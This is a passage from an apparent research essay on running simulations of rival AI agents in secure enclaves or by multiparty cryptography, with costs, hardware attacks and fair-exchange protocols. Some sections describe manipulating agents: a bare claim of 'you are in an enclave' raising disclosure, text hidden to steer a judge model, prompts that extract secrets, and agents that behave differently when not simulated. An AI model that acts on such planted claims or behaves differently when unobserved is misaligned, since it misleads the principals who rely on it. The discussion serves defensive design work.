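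2. The machine loads the program, which creates a fresh pair of keys inside the enclave. Each principal sends a nonce and receives an attestation covering both the program and its public key.
3. Each principal encrypts its agent with that public key and sends it in. The machine's owner handles only data that it can't read. The program also signs a hash of each agent, which settles any later dispute about which agents took part.
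4. The program makes the random draws, runs the levels from the deepest upwards and keeps the record in shielded memory.
5. The program releases the agreed result, with a signature that ties it to the program and to both agents' hashes.
6. The program erases the agents, their reasoning and its own keys.

The last step, ensuring that nothing remains after a run, was hard to guarantee on early hardware. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) noted in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs had no mechanism for this, so operators had to resort to measures such as cutting the power.

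Attestation itself takes little time, adding less than 0.2% to the running time in Duddu and He's tests. Hashing a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute and is done only once per model. If that time grew in proportion to size, hashing a trillion-parameter model would take about two hours.

Most of the parts already exist in a working system. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, which hosts many mutually distrustful agents in one sealed virtual machine with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. Omega isolates the agents from one another inside that machine, which avoids the start-up time of about 18 seconds per agent that separate sealed machines would need. It also checks every message and tool call against a written policy and keeps a log that reveals tampering. Bodea and colleagues did not build Omega for joint simulation, but a simulation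 program could use the same isolation and message channels.

### Which duties the hardware takes over

The enclave's greatest strength is that it runs the simulation faithfully. The simulation probability is part of the attested program, so nobody can secretly lower it to save computation or insert a forged move into the record. The enclave also hides each agent's code from the other agent and from the machine's owner.

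Hiding the depth depends on how the principals write the program. The program should give the agents no clock and no network connection, since either could carry a hint about the level. Duddu and He point out that timing can also leak information to an outside observer, who can estimate the length of a model's answer from how long the machine takes to generate it. Their system therefore always generates the same amount of text and discards the padding.

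Agents can receive equal inputs at every level only if the enclave contains everything they see. It can contain a price list but not a live bank, and once an agent contacts a real bank, the enclave no longer controls the bank's responses.

Sealed hardware can attest to which agent a principal submitted, but it cannot ensure that this agent is a true copy of the one the principal will use. The principal may still act through a different agent unless the enclave also carries out the real move.

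If the simulations run in an enclave while the real agents run on their principals' own servers, an agent that can request an attestation could learn whether it is real or a copy. To prevent this, either the real agents must also run in the enclave, or the program must block agents at every level from requesting attestations and leave the checking to the principals.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

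The most developed economic case for putting rival agents in sealed hardware concerns the sale of an idea. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies an inventor who needs an investor. The investor won't pay for an idea without inspecting it, but after the inspection the investor can use the idea without paying. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox.

Suppose an idea is worth $10 million with the investor's backing and $4 million without it. If the inventor explains the idea, the investor takes it and pays nothing. The inventor foresees this, stays silent, and ends up with $4 million. The investor gets nothing, and the possible gain of $6 million is lost.

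Now each side sends an agent into an enclave. The investor gives its agent a budget. The inventor's agent explains the whole idea, and the two agents bargain over a price. If both accept, the program releases the idea and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from trade equally, so the inventor receives $7 million and the investor keeps $3 million. In general, if the inventor could realise a fraction α of the idea's value without the investor, the price is (1 + α)/2 of the full value. With perfect hardware and perfectly loyal agents, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

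The agents in this model don't need to simulate anything, because the program enforces the deal. Joint simulation is for encounters in which the enclave can't enforce a deal. But both uses of the enclave require rivals to expose their agents' secrets to the same machine, so the model's limits on security matter for both.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate how valuable a secret can be before breaking the hardware becomes worthwhile. They split the secret among five cloud companies, so that any three must collude to recover it. The colluders share the secret's value if they succeed, and each pays a penalty if caught. With an assumed 4.4% chance of detection and a penalty of $7.5 billion each, collusion is unprofitable for secrets worth less than about $1 billion. For a more valuable idea, the inventor would reveal only a part worth that much.

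They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. The 4.4% figure assumes that larger conspiracies attract extra attention. If each company's chance of detection were independent of the others', the limit would fall to about $340 million. If one company held the whole secret, the same formula would give only about $38 million. The last figure is probably the most relevant to joint simulation. Companies can easily store a secret in pieces, but a large AI agent normally has to be entirely on one operator's machines while it runs.

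The model also allows for agents that make mistakes, so the investor's agent may offer too much or too little by a random amount. The budget caps any overpayment, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer that is too low. In one example, the values of ideas are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct price is 60% of the value. Without a cap, the investor profits on average only while errors stay below 0.4 in either direction. A cap raises that limit to 0.6.

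Stephenson and colleagues conclude that these two safeguards preserve most of the gains from trade. Their own set-up suggests a weaker conclusion. The safeguards protect both sides from losses, but many good deals still fail because half of all errors are underpayments and every underpayment prevents the deal.

### Agents that can commit to forget

An enclave that erases an agent's memory gives the agent an ability that people lack. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) models this ability as an imaginary pill that leaves a player unable to tell apart some situations it could tell apart before. The other players see it take the pill, and it can't recover the memory later. The paper defines this formally and works through examples, but doesn't prove a general theorem about when forgetting helps.

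In one example, a pharmacist sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer will pay per day is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If the pharmacist remembers the first day, she infers from a purchase that the customer values the product highly, and she raises the price. The customer foresees this and is less willing to buy on the first day. In equilibrium she charges 0.3 on the first day, and only customers who would pay at least 0.6 buy. On the second day she charges 0.6 to those who bought and 0.3 to the others. Over the two days she earns an average of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. If the customer can see that she will forget him overnight, she charges 0.5 on both days, half of the customers buy each day, and she earns an average of 0.5 in total.

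Forgetting can also give a bargainer an advantage. Suppose a carpet seller asks $10,000, a buyer offers $4,000, and each waits for the other to give in. If the buyer visibly makes himself unable to remember how long he has waited, the seller learns that holding out will not work. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun construct, the seller concedes.

Erasing everything after a joint simulation stops a principal from using, in later negotiations, what its agent learned about the other side. But an agent that had visibly chosen to forget the record during the session could not punish a defection, so its opponent could defect safely. The program should therefore erase memories only after the real moves, and should not let an agent request erasure earlier.

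### Do language models believe they are in an enclave?

A rational inventor's agent should disclose everything inside a secure enclave and little or nothing outside one. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate under enclave rules formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that negotiated normally.

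In the new experiment, ten models played the inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked each for the full technical details of an invention. Bottazzi and Park used ten inventions and four scenarios, with five runs of each combination, for 2,000 runs in all. They told the model in the prompt that it was not in an enclave in the first scenario, and that it was in the other three. In the last two scenarios, the model also had to call a tool that checked the attestation, which passed in one and failed in the other. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

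| Model | Told "no enclave" | Told "enclave" | Told "enclave", check passes | Told "enclave", check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
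| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| All ten | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

A failed check made every model disclose less. After a successful check, seven models disclosed more than they did on the bare claim, and three disclosed less. Average disclosure rose only from 0.45 to 0.47 because it fell sharply in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without those two models, the average rise is about 0.15. Both disclosed nothing in at least half of their runs after a successful check, possibly because they reported the result of the check and stopped there.

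Bottazzi and Park did not use a real enclave, and the tool returned a scripted result. They argue that this matters little, since a model gets information about its surroundings only through text. That reliance on text is also a security problem, because anyone who controls the text can write "you are in an enclave", and that sentence alone raised average disclosure by almost half. Newer models may assess the evidence better, but they can still check the hardware only through text. It is safer for each principal to verify the attestation itself before its agent enters, and to tell the agent how freely it may speak.

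### What sealing costs

Confidential computing slows GPUs because the machine has to encrypt the data that moves between chips. The penalty depends heavily on the set-up.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models on a single GPU at a fixed rate of requests. With confidential computing turned on, the smaller model took 21% longer to answer and its total output fell by 15%. The larger model took 27% longer and its total output fell by 17%.

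The newer B200 can do better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software. The loss was 30% to 40% with standard software, mainly because it sent the GPU many small commands, each of which confidential computing delayed by a fixed amount. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in a low figure, and they left out the time for attestation and start-up.

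A joint simulation runs its levels one after another with only a few agents at a time, so it is not an ideal workload for sealed hardware. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the speed penalty on the H200 was high for small batches and short inputs and shrank as they grew. Even so, speed is not the main obstacle, because a 27% penalty would lengthen an encounter of 100 one-minute plays from an hour and forty minutes to just over two hours.

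### A pilot with a model and a secret test

Model developers and outside testers have a similar problem. The developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the tester doesn't want to hand over its questions because the developer could train on them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has run a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which a model was tested on a set of questions inside an enclave and only the results came out.

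The partners used a small open model and public questions in place of real secrets. The pilot therefore showed that the procedure works, but not that either side would trust it with real secrets. It also involved only one developer's model. A joint simulation is a larger step because two rivals must each submit a working agent.

### When one principal owns the building

Enclaves protect best against an owner who attacks through software. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers published several attacks on the leading products.

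| Attack | Published | Products affected | Access needed | Makers' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access to the server | Physical attacks are outside the products' scope |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel SGX | Physical access to the server | Same |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and through them the attestation of Nvidia GPUs | Physical access to the server | Intel and AMD gave the same answer |
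| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | AMD issued a fix |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | AMD issued a fix |

The hardware makers fixed the flaws that attackers could exploit through software. They did not promise protection against someone who can open the server, although the equipment for the physical attacks cost at most about $1,000. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from Omega's threat model.

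This matters a great deal if one of the principals hosts the session. If firm A is the host, it has unlimited time alone with the machine, and a motive to open it if firm B's agent is valuable. If A obtains the key that signs attestations, it can imitate a genuine enclave. B would then receive a valid attestation and send its agent to a machine that doesn't protect it. A could read the agent, run it privately as often as it liked and forge the record.

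As host, A has an advantage even if the enclave is secure, because it controls the power supply and the network. Suppose the depth of the nest decides which agent gives way, with roughly equal chances. If A sees the result first and doesn't like it, it can withhold B's copy, report a crash and ask for a new session. With two such restarts, A's chance of a favourable result rises from a half to seven-eighths. The contract could penalize the host for every interrupted session, but that would also penalize an honest host for real power cuts.

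The principals could instead each host a machine and run the same session on both, with the same random numbers. If the agents' runs are exactly repeatable, a forged record on one machine would not match the record on the other. But copies of both agents would then be in both buildings, which makes theft easier.

A neutral data centre is a better answer. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding "proof of cloud", meaning evidence that the machine is in a cloud company's data centre, where the interested parties can't reach it. This brings back an institution, but one that only has to control physical access and keep the power on. It never handles the agents. It can also be a large company with a lot to lose.

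Rival states would still have to worry about the chip's maker, since anyone who holds the maker's keys can make a fake enclave pass as genuine. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China has as much reason to distrust their attestations as an American evaluator's. The case for cryptography that does not depend on a chip or a locked room grows stronger as the stakes rise, even though it requires much more computation.

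### A trusted model inside the enclave

In the arrangements described so far, the enclave runs code that the principals can read line by line. Shumailov and colleagues propose putting an AI model in the enclave as the trusted third party, where it reads both sides' secrets and releases only a verdict. In their simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, a format for the two numbers, and two permitted answers, "first" and "second".

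Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. First, the model must retain nothing between uses. Second, information must flow only through channels the parties have fixed in advance, and the parties must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. Third, the model must be capable of the task and trustworthy in carrying it out. They say all three are only partly achievable at present.

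The proposal is most attractive for questions that nobody can express as an exact calculation. For example, two research groups may want to find out, without revealing their ideas, whether they are working on the same problem. The owner of a private program may want to assure users that it respects their wishes without showing them the code. A public model could read the code and report any violation.

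The last example would suit joint simulation well. A model could read both agents' instructions and report only whether either agent's instructions tell it to behave differently in the real encounter. A simulation can miss such an instruction, because the simulated copies may never meet the condition that triggers it.

The main objection is that the principals have to trust the model instead of a person. Shumailov and colleagues concede this, but reply that the principals can rely on the model's limits instead of a person's honesty, because a model that keeps nothing and can answer only "yes" or "no" can reveal little of their information.

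This reply works fairly well for secrecy if the parties also limit the number of questions. A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but twenty can single out one possibility among a million.

Limiting answers to a permitted format does not ensure that they are correct. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 small networks of points, each coloured with three colours, and asked it to check that no two linked points shared a colour. Only 35% of its answers were right. That model is long out of date, and ordinary code does this job perfectly, but the proposal is meant for cases where there is no such code to check the model against.

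The principals also write the text that the model reads and have an interest in its verdict, so one of them could hide a passage in its agent's instructions to steer the model. If the model is open, that principal can test the passage on its own copy beforehand. The parties can verify that a closed model is the one they agreed on, but they can't inspect it, and one of them may have developed it.

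Duddu and He built a system of this kind and tested how often it leaked sensitive details. They ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in an enclave and asked them questions designed to extract those details. Without defences, between 49% and 100% of the answers leaked some. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checked every answer and rewrote the suspicious ones. Leakage fell to between 0% and 4%. Generating an answer took 2 to 3 seconds, checking it took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it took another 29.4 seconds.

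Two features of the test make the low figures less reassuring. The owners had to list their sensitive details in advance, which is harder for a negotiating strategy than for a name or an address. Duddu and He also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check answers for paraphrased secrets and to judge afterwards whether any had escaped, so both steps may have missed the same leaks. Their separate search for exact wording avoids this problem, and it also found leakage of at most 4% under these attacks.

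A principal disadvantaged by a verdict would also have little chance to contest it, because the verdict comes without reasons and an auditor has nothing to examine once the enclave has erased its contents.

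## Cryptography in place of a trusted operator

If an institution or an enclave runs the simulation, the principals still depend on an outsider, either a firm's staff or a chip's maker. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might remove that dependence. The players would run the simulation jointly, and if one of them deviated from its part of the computation, nobody would learn anything. Cryptographers have known how to do most of this since the 1980s. But a principal can still quit after seeing the result and before the other side sees it, and running a large AI model this way is very slow.

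### Computing on shares

Secure multiparty computation is a family of protocols that let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Many of these protocols use secret sharing, in which each party splits its input into random-looking pieces and gives one piece to each participating computer.

Suppose Alice's input is 40, Bob's is 25, and they want the total. Three computers calculate it using arithmetic that wraps around at 100, so 165 counts as 65.

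| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total, wrapped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's shares | 73 | 88 | 79 | 40 |
| Bob's shares | 12 | 51 | 62 | 25 |
| Sum on each computer | 85 | 39 | 41 | 65 |

Alice picks her first two shares at random and chooses the third to make the total right. Someone who breaks into computers 1 and 2 finds Alice's shares 73 and 88, which fit every possible input equally well. Each computer adds the shares it holds and publishes the sum, and the three sums combine to give the answer, 65. Alice can then subtract her own 40 to get Bob's number, because the protocol doesn't hide anything that can be worked out from the result and her own input.

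Multiplication is harder because the computers have to exchange messages. Beforehand, they need shares of two random numbers a and b that nobody knows, and of their product ab. To multiply two secrets x and y, they publish x − a and y − b, which reveal nothing because a and b are random. Each computer can then work out its own share of

xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

With x = 6, y = 7, a = 15 and b = 32, this is 480 − 288 − 375 + 225 = 42. Additions and multiplications are enough for any computation, including a neural network. But every multiplication uses up fresh random numbers, and even comparing two secret numbers takes many multiplications.

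### One level of the recursion

For a joint simulation, each principal first splits its agent into shares and distributes them among the computers. The computers hold the agent from then on, and the principal can't change it partway through.

1. They draw the hidden coin. If the simulation probability is 0.9, each computer contributes a secret random digit from 0 to 9, and together they add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. A 0 means "stop". The result is random as long as one computer chose its digit at random.
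2. They feed the shared record into both shared agents and compute shares of the two moves.
3. They add the moves to the record, still in shares, and go up a level.
4. After the top level, they publish their shares of whatever the principals agreed to reveal.

The copies have no clock or network connection, so they can't find out how many levels lie above them, but their principals can, because each principal's own computer shows how many levels it has run. This matters if the depth decides who wins, as when two agents take turns. The computers could hide the depth by always running the same number of plays and secretly discarding those below the true starting level. At p = 0.9, running 66 plays every time would cover all but about one encounter in a thousand, though the average encounter needs only 10. But a fixed number is a publicly known cap, which undoes cooperation. A compromise is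 to draw the depth in secret and disclose it only rounded up, say to the next multiple of ten.

Secret sharing also eases the conflict between secrecy and accountability that an institution faces when deciding how long to keep its logs. Each computer can keep its shares, which are useless alone, and an auditor can reopen the run only if enough holders agree.

### Who receives the last message

In the stronger protocols, every share carries a check value that its holder can't forge, so the other computers notice a false share and stop. If they stop before the final step, everyone is left with only random-looking numbers, so Kovarik and colleagues' all-or-nothing property holds. It can fail at the final step, because one side may receive the other's share first and then withhold its own.

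The usual security standard for two parties, security with abort, allows a cheater to get its output and deny the honest side one. Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, explain the standard with an imaginary trusted party that gives the cheater its output first, then lets the cheater decide whether the honest side gets its own.

Releasing the result a little at a time does not fully solve the problem. In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, Cleve (1986) studied two computers that exchange messages for r rounds to agree on a random bit, where each must end with a bit even if the other quits. Cleve proved that if they always agree when both are honest, one of them can quit in a way that shifts the other's bit away from even odds by at least 1/(8r + 2).

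The proof uses each computer's default, the bit it would output if the other quit at that moment. Before the first message the two defaults are independent, so they match only by chance. After the last message they always match. At some point in between, one computer's default must predict the result better than the other's. That computer can quit if the likely result is unfavorable and continue otherwise. Cleve lists 4r + 1 simple strategies of this kind and shows that their average bias is at least 1/(8r + 2), so at least one must have a bias that large. Stronger encryption doesn't help, because these strategies only require following the protocol and choosing when to quit.

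More rounds lower Cleve's minimum, which is about 0.12 percentage points with 100 rounds. Moran and colleagues found a protocol that comes within about twice that minimum, or 0.25 points. The protocol has a secret round. Messages before it carry no information about the result, and quitting after it is useless, so a quitter has to guess when it comes. Agents in a joint simulation are in a similar position because they can't tell which play counts.

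A coin toss has only two possible results. Moran and colleagues report that Gordon and Katz extended the method to other computations with few possible results, where the quitter's advantage shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, limiting the advantage to 1% with four possible results would take about 160,000 rounds. Gordon and Katz also found a computation with very many possible inputs and results for which no protocol comes close to fairness. Principals who worry about quitting should therefore release only the final moves, not a long transcript.

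### What a quitter gains

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a party that quits early may gain nothing. Suppose Alice's computer learns that every play ended in mutual cooperation, and she then cuts the connection. If Bob's agent defects whenever the connection breaks, Alice gets 1 instead of 2. If his agent cooperated, she could defect and get 3. Cleve's theorem is not a problem here because it applies when the honest side must carry on and produce a fair result. However, Bob's rule also leads to mutual defection after every accidental crash.

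When chance decides who wins, a party that sees the result first can gain by quitting if it has lost. Suppose two shipping firms want the same harbour slot, worth $10 million to whichever gets it. If they fight over it, each ends up with $2 million. Their agents instead agree to award it by whether the depth is odd or even, with roughly equal chances, so each firm expects $5 million. Now suppose firm A always sees the result first and quits whenever it has lost. The firms then fight, and A gets $2 million instead of nothing. This raises A's expected gain to $6 million and lowers B's to $1 million, less than the $2 million B would get by refusing to take part.

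The firms can fix this by choosing a different agreement. If the winner pays the loser $3 million, the winner keeps $7 million. Both firms prefer that to a fight, so neither gains by quitting after a loss. More generally, a principal gains from this kind of quitting only when some possible result leaves it worse off than having no agreement.

A party that quits also keeps what it has learned, and no default rule can undo that. If Alice quits after seeing in the record that Bob's agent dropped its price from $90,000 to $60,000, she will know this the next time they negotiate, while Bob will have learned nothing about her agent.

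### Ways to stop a quitter

One remedy is to use several computers and rely on an honest majority. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* proves that a group can compute any function privately if fewer than half its members are malicious and all can broadcast to one another. If a member quits, the others hold enough shares to finish without it. If half or more are malicious, Cleve's limit applies again, as Beimel, Omri and Orlov's *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* points out.

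If two principals run one computer each, they have an honest majority only if both are honest, so they have to bring in outsiders. They would then have several third parties but would need to trust each one less. If each institution has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt majority is 0.7% with three institutions and 0.12% with five, compared with 5% for a single operator. These figures assume that the institutions fail independently, which is doubtful if they use the same software or answer to the same government.

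Another remedy is for each principal to deposit money beforehand and get it back by publishing its final share on time. Otherwise the money goes to the other side. *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2014) shows how a cryptocurrency's ledger can handle such deposits automatically. In the harbour example without the side payment, quitting after a loss brings firm A $2 million, so a slightly larger deposit would deter it. Compensating B fully would take a deposit of $8 million, because A's quitting leaves B with $2 million instead of $10 million.

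A deposit deters quitting only if the parties can estimate the gain from quitting in advance and can afford to lock up that much money. They also have to trust the ledger, which relies on honest participants controlling most of the computing power or money behind it. A state that expects a military advantage from quitting might accept losing its deposit.

The principals can also use a third party that acts only in a dispute. Asokan, Schunter and Waidner (1997) developed this idea in *Optimistic Protocols for Fair Exchange*. Before the final step, each principal gives the other its last share encrypted with the third party's key, along with a proof that the right share is inside. They then exchange the unencrypted shares. If A quits after reading B's share, B takes the encrypted copy of A's share to the third party, which decrypts it.

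Quitting gains A nothing, so the third party should rarely have to act. It holds only a key, not the agents. If it secretly helps A, A can see the result without B seeing it, but B's agent is still not exposed. For two principals this is probably the most practical remedy, because the role is small enough for a court or a bank to fill without understanding AI.

### Replacing a mediator with conversation

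Game theorists have studied a related question about players who are selfish rather than malicious. They ask whether the players could reach the same outcome just by talking to each other as they could with a trusted mediator who hears each player's private information and tells each one what to do.

Halpern and Teague (2004) pointed out in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* that if each player would most like to be the only one to learn a secret, nobody sends its share in a round that everyone knows is the last. Their solution is to make the decisive round unpredictable. Suppose learning the secret alone is worth 3, learning it together is worth 2, and not learning it is worth 1. If the current round is decisive with probability β, and the others stop for good when someone quits, then quitting yields 3β + (1 − β) = 1 + 2β. Staying yields 2, which is at least as good when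 β is no more than 1/2. An agent considering whether to defect from a joint simulation faces the same calculation.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern, 2006) extended this work to groups in which up to k players collude for gain and up to t others behave in any way. Together with a later paper on lower bounds, it showed that whether conversation can replace the mediator depends on the number of players, n. If n is greater than 3k + 3t, conversation can replace the mediator completely, even if the players don't know each other's payoffs, and the conversation has a fixed maximum length.

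With one selfish deviator and no erratic players, four or more players can do this. Three can too, but in general they must know each other's payoffs and have a way to punish a deviator, and there is no fixed limit on how long they may have to talk. Two players need cryptography and can replace the mediator only approximately. They need more time the greater the temptation to cheat and the smaller they want the remaining gain from cheating to be. This agrees with Cleve's result, since two parties can shrink a quitter's advantage by adding rounds but can't remove it.

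The punishment that three players need is often available in joint simulation, because they can all go back to defecting. But these results also assume that computation uses few enough resources for the players to carry out whatever the mediator would have done.

### The sugar-beet auction

Danish farmers used multiparty computation for a real market in January 2008. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues) describes this as the first large-scale practical application of the technique. Several thousand farmers held contracts to grow sugar beets for Danisco, the only processor in Denmark. The EU had cut its support for the crop, and the contracts needed to move to the farms that could grow beets most profitably.

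The solution was a double auction. Each farmer stated how much he would buy or sell at each possible price, and the auctioneer looked for the price at which supply matched demand. The farmers didn't want Danisco to be the auctioneer, because the bids would reveal their finances, which Danisco could use when renegotiating their contracts. Danisco didn't want the growers' association, DKS, to run the auction alone, partly because some contracts served as security for farmers' debts to Danisco. A consulting firm would have been expensive, and both sides would still have had to agree on who could see the data.

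Danisco, DKS and the research project that built the system shared the auctioneer's role. Each held one share of every bid. A single share revealed nothing, but any two of the three parties could have combined theirs to reconstruct the bids. The protocol also relied on all three following it faithfully. Bogetoft and colleagues say that none of them seriously suspected the others of an active attack, and that none wanted the responsibility of storing the bids.

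The sugar beet auction had 1,229 bidders and 4,000 possible prices, which came to about 9 million numbers. The computers added up supply and demand using secret shares, then found the right price by repeatedly halving the range, which took about 12 secure comparisons. Three laptops finished in about half an hour, according to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, and some 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. About 80% of the farmers who answered a survey said it was important to them to keep their bids confidential.

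Bogetoft and colleagues also argue against pooling the data in sealed hardware. Even if nobody can break into it, the hardware holds everyone's data in readable form, and someone has to install it, update it and back it up. The rivals would then have to agree on those procedures, a negotiation that multiparty computation avoids. Bogetoft and colleagues think it more natural for each party to use sealed hardware to protect its own share.

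The auction resembles the donation example, in which Cecile runs two small programs. If each program makes one comparison per play, an encounter at p = 0.99 needs about 200 comparisons on average. The auction's basic comparison method took fewer than 20 rounds of messages, so an average encounter would take at most about 4,000 rounds, or 16 seconds at 4 milliseconds per round. Alice and Bob could therefore use existing cryptography in place of Cecile, except to make the payment and to solve the problem of quitting.

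### What it costs to run a language model

A language model requires much more computation than an auction. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, performs roughly ten billion multiplications to read 128 tokens (words or parts of words).

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) splits this work between two computers with one GPU each. One pass over 128 tokens, which is enough to produce one new token, took 1.07 seconds for GPT-2 and 5.1 seconds for GPT-Neo, a larger model from 2021. Each GPT-Neo pass also needed 3.9 gigabytes of messages and used up 65.7 gigabytes of random material prepared in advance. Running another model, BERT-base, on four times as much text took 4.6 times as long and required seven times as much communication. This is a problem for a joint simulation because the record grows with every play.

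These figures rest on three favourable assumptions: both computers follow the protocol, a dealer prepares the random material, and the model is public, so the protocol only has to hide the text. The last assumption suits two principals who use the same open model with secret instructions. But a dealer whom both sides trust is itself a third party, and replacing the dealer with another protocol would take extra time, as would protecting against computers that cheat. Adding computers to obtain an honest majority also slows the computation. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that in tests on small neural networks, the time rose from less than a second with two parties to several seconds with five, even without network delay.

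Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages, because a single computer can calculate directly on encrypted numbers. ERCIM News illustrates this with powers of two. If 2³ stands for an encrypted 3 and 2⁴ for an encrypted 4, multiplying them gives 2⁷, an encrypted 7. In a joint simulation, neither principal could hold the decryption key alone, so they would have to split it and decrypt the result together, and either could quit at that point.

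*Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) reaches 1.61 seconds per token at best, when it processes about 1,000 tokens together. The method appears to encrypt only a small rank-8 add-on to the model, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the rank. If that held for a full layer 4,096 numbers wide, a common size in models with 7 billion parameters, one token would take about 14 minutes. *ENSI* (2025) uses homomorphic encryption for a model with 700 million parameters and inputs of 2,048 tokens, which it describes as the largest known scale of secure inference, though the strongest current models are probably far larger.

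Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a result is correct without revealing the secret data behind it, allow a different arrangement. Each principal publishes a fingerprint of its agent, runs the agent on its own machines at full speed, and proves that the agent chose each move in response to the common record. The principal knows the depth, but can't pass that knowledge to the agent if the proof also fixes the agent's instructions and random numbers. The principal can still refuse to continue when it dislikes a move.

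In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved a full pass of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. One pass can cover a whole answer, because the text already exists when the proof begins. Several machines can also generate proofs for different plays in parallel.

The table applies these speeds to a play in which each of two agents writes 100 tokens. It includes an older result from PUMA, a 2023 multiparty system that took 200 seconds per token on LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

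| Method and model | One play | p = 0.5 (2 plays on average) | p = 0.9 (10 plays) | p = 0.99 (100 plays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty computation, GPT-Neo | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| Multiparty computation, LLaMA-7B | 11 hours | 22 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| Homomorphic encryption, add-on only | 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 54 minutes | 9 hours |
| Zero-knowledge proof, 13 billion parameters | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 5 hours | 50 hours |

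The multiparty figures are based on the computers rereading the whole text for every new token. Reusing earlier work, as ordinary systems do, would shorten the times. But the table leaves out the growing record, and the homomorphic figure is based on a speed that a model writing one token at a time would probably not reach. At p = 0.99, the GPT-Neo encounter would also use up 1.3 million gigabytes of random material. Sealed hardware adds far less overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a loss of only 4% to 8% in the output of Nvidia's H100.

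### Hardware now, cryptography where it is affordable

ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, bases a programme on this difference in overhead. The programme aims to have AI agents negotiate and check agreements on behalf of people who don't trust each other. Its thesis, *Scaling Trust*, proposes using secure hardware now for low-stakes interactions. When more is at stake, it recommends cryptography if the task is light or the parties can bear the overhead.

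The thesis lists abilities that agents have and people lack, such as observing how another agent responds to inputs and simulating its behaviour from its code. It links to Kovarik and colleagues' paper in this list. ARIA plans to pay for open-source tools, basic research and public contests with multi-million-pound prize funds. In one suggested contest, two agents negotiate through hardware that erases their private data if the deal fails. ARIA does not expect to fund commitment devices, which bind an agent to a future action, but hopes to find partners for that work. A joint simulation would need something like these devices to bind the real agents.

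ARIA's rule is sensible, but it doesn't fit joint simulation well because a larger temptation to betray requires more plays, and therefore more computation. An encounter of 100 plays would take LLaMA-7B 46 days at the speed in the table. Two governments might wait that long for an important agreement, but they would be very unlikely to let such a weak model negotiate it.

They could instead have a strong model reason beforehand and write a short program for the encounter, like those that Alice and Bob send to Cecile. The joint computation would then run only the two programs, which could take seconds. But a short program can respond only to situations its author foresaw, so this would work for setting a price or dividing a budget, but not for an open-ended negotiation.

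## The case that mediators, contracts or open code serve better

If two short programs can settle a price or divide a budget, an ordinary contract might do the same with less trouble. This possibility leads to the strongest argument against joint simulation, a dilemma about what the operator does after the simulations end.

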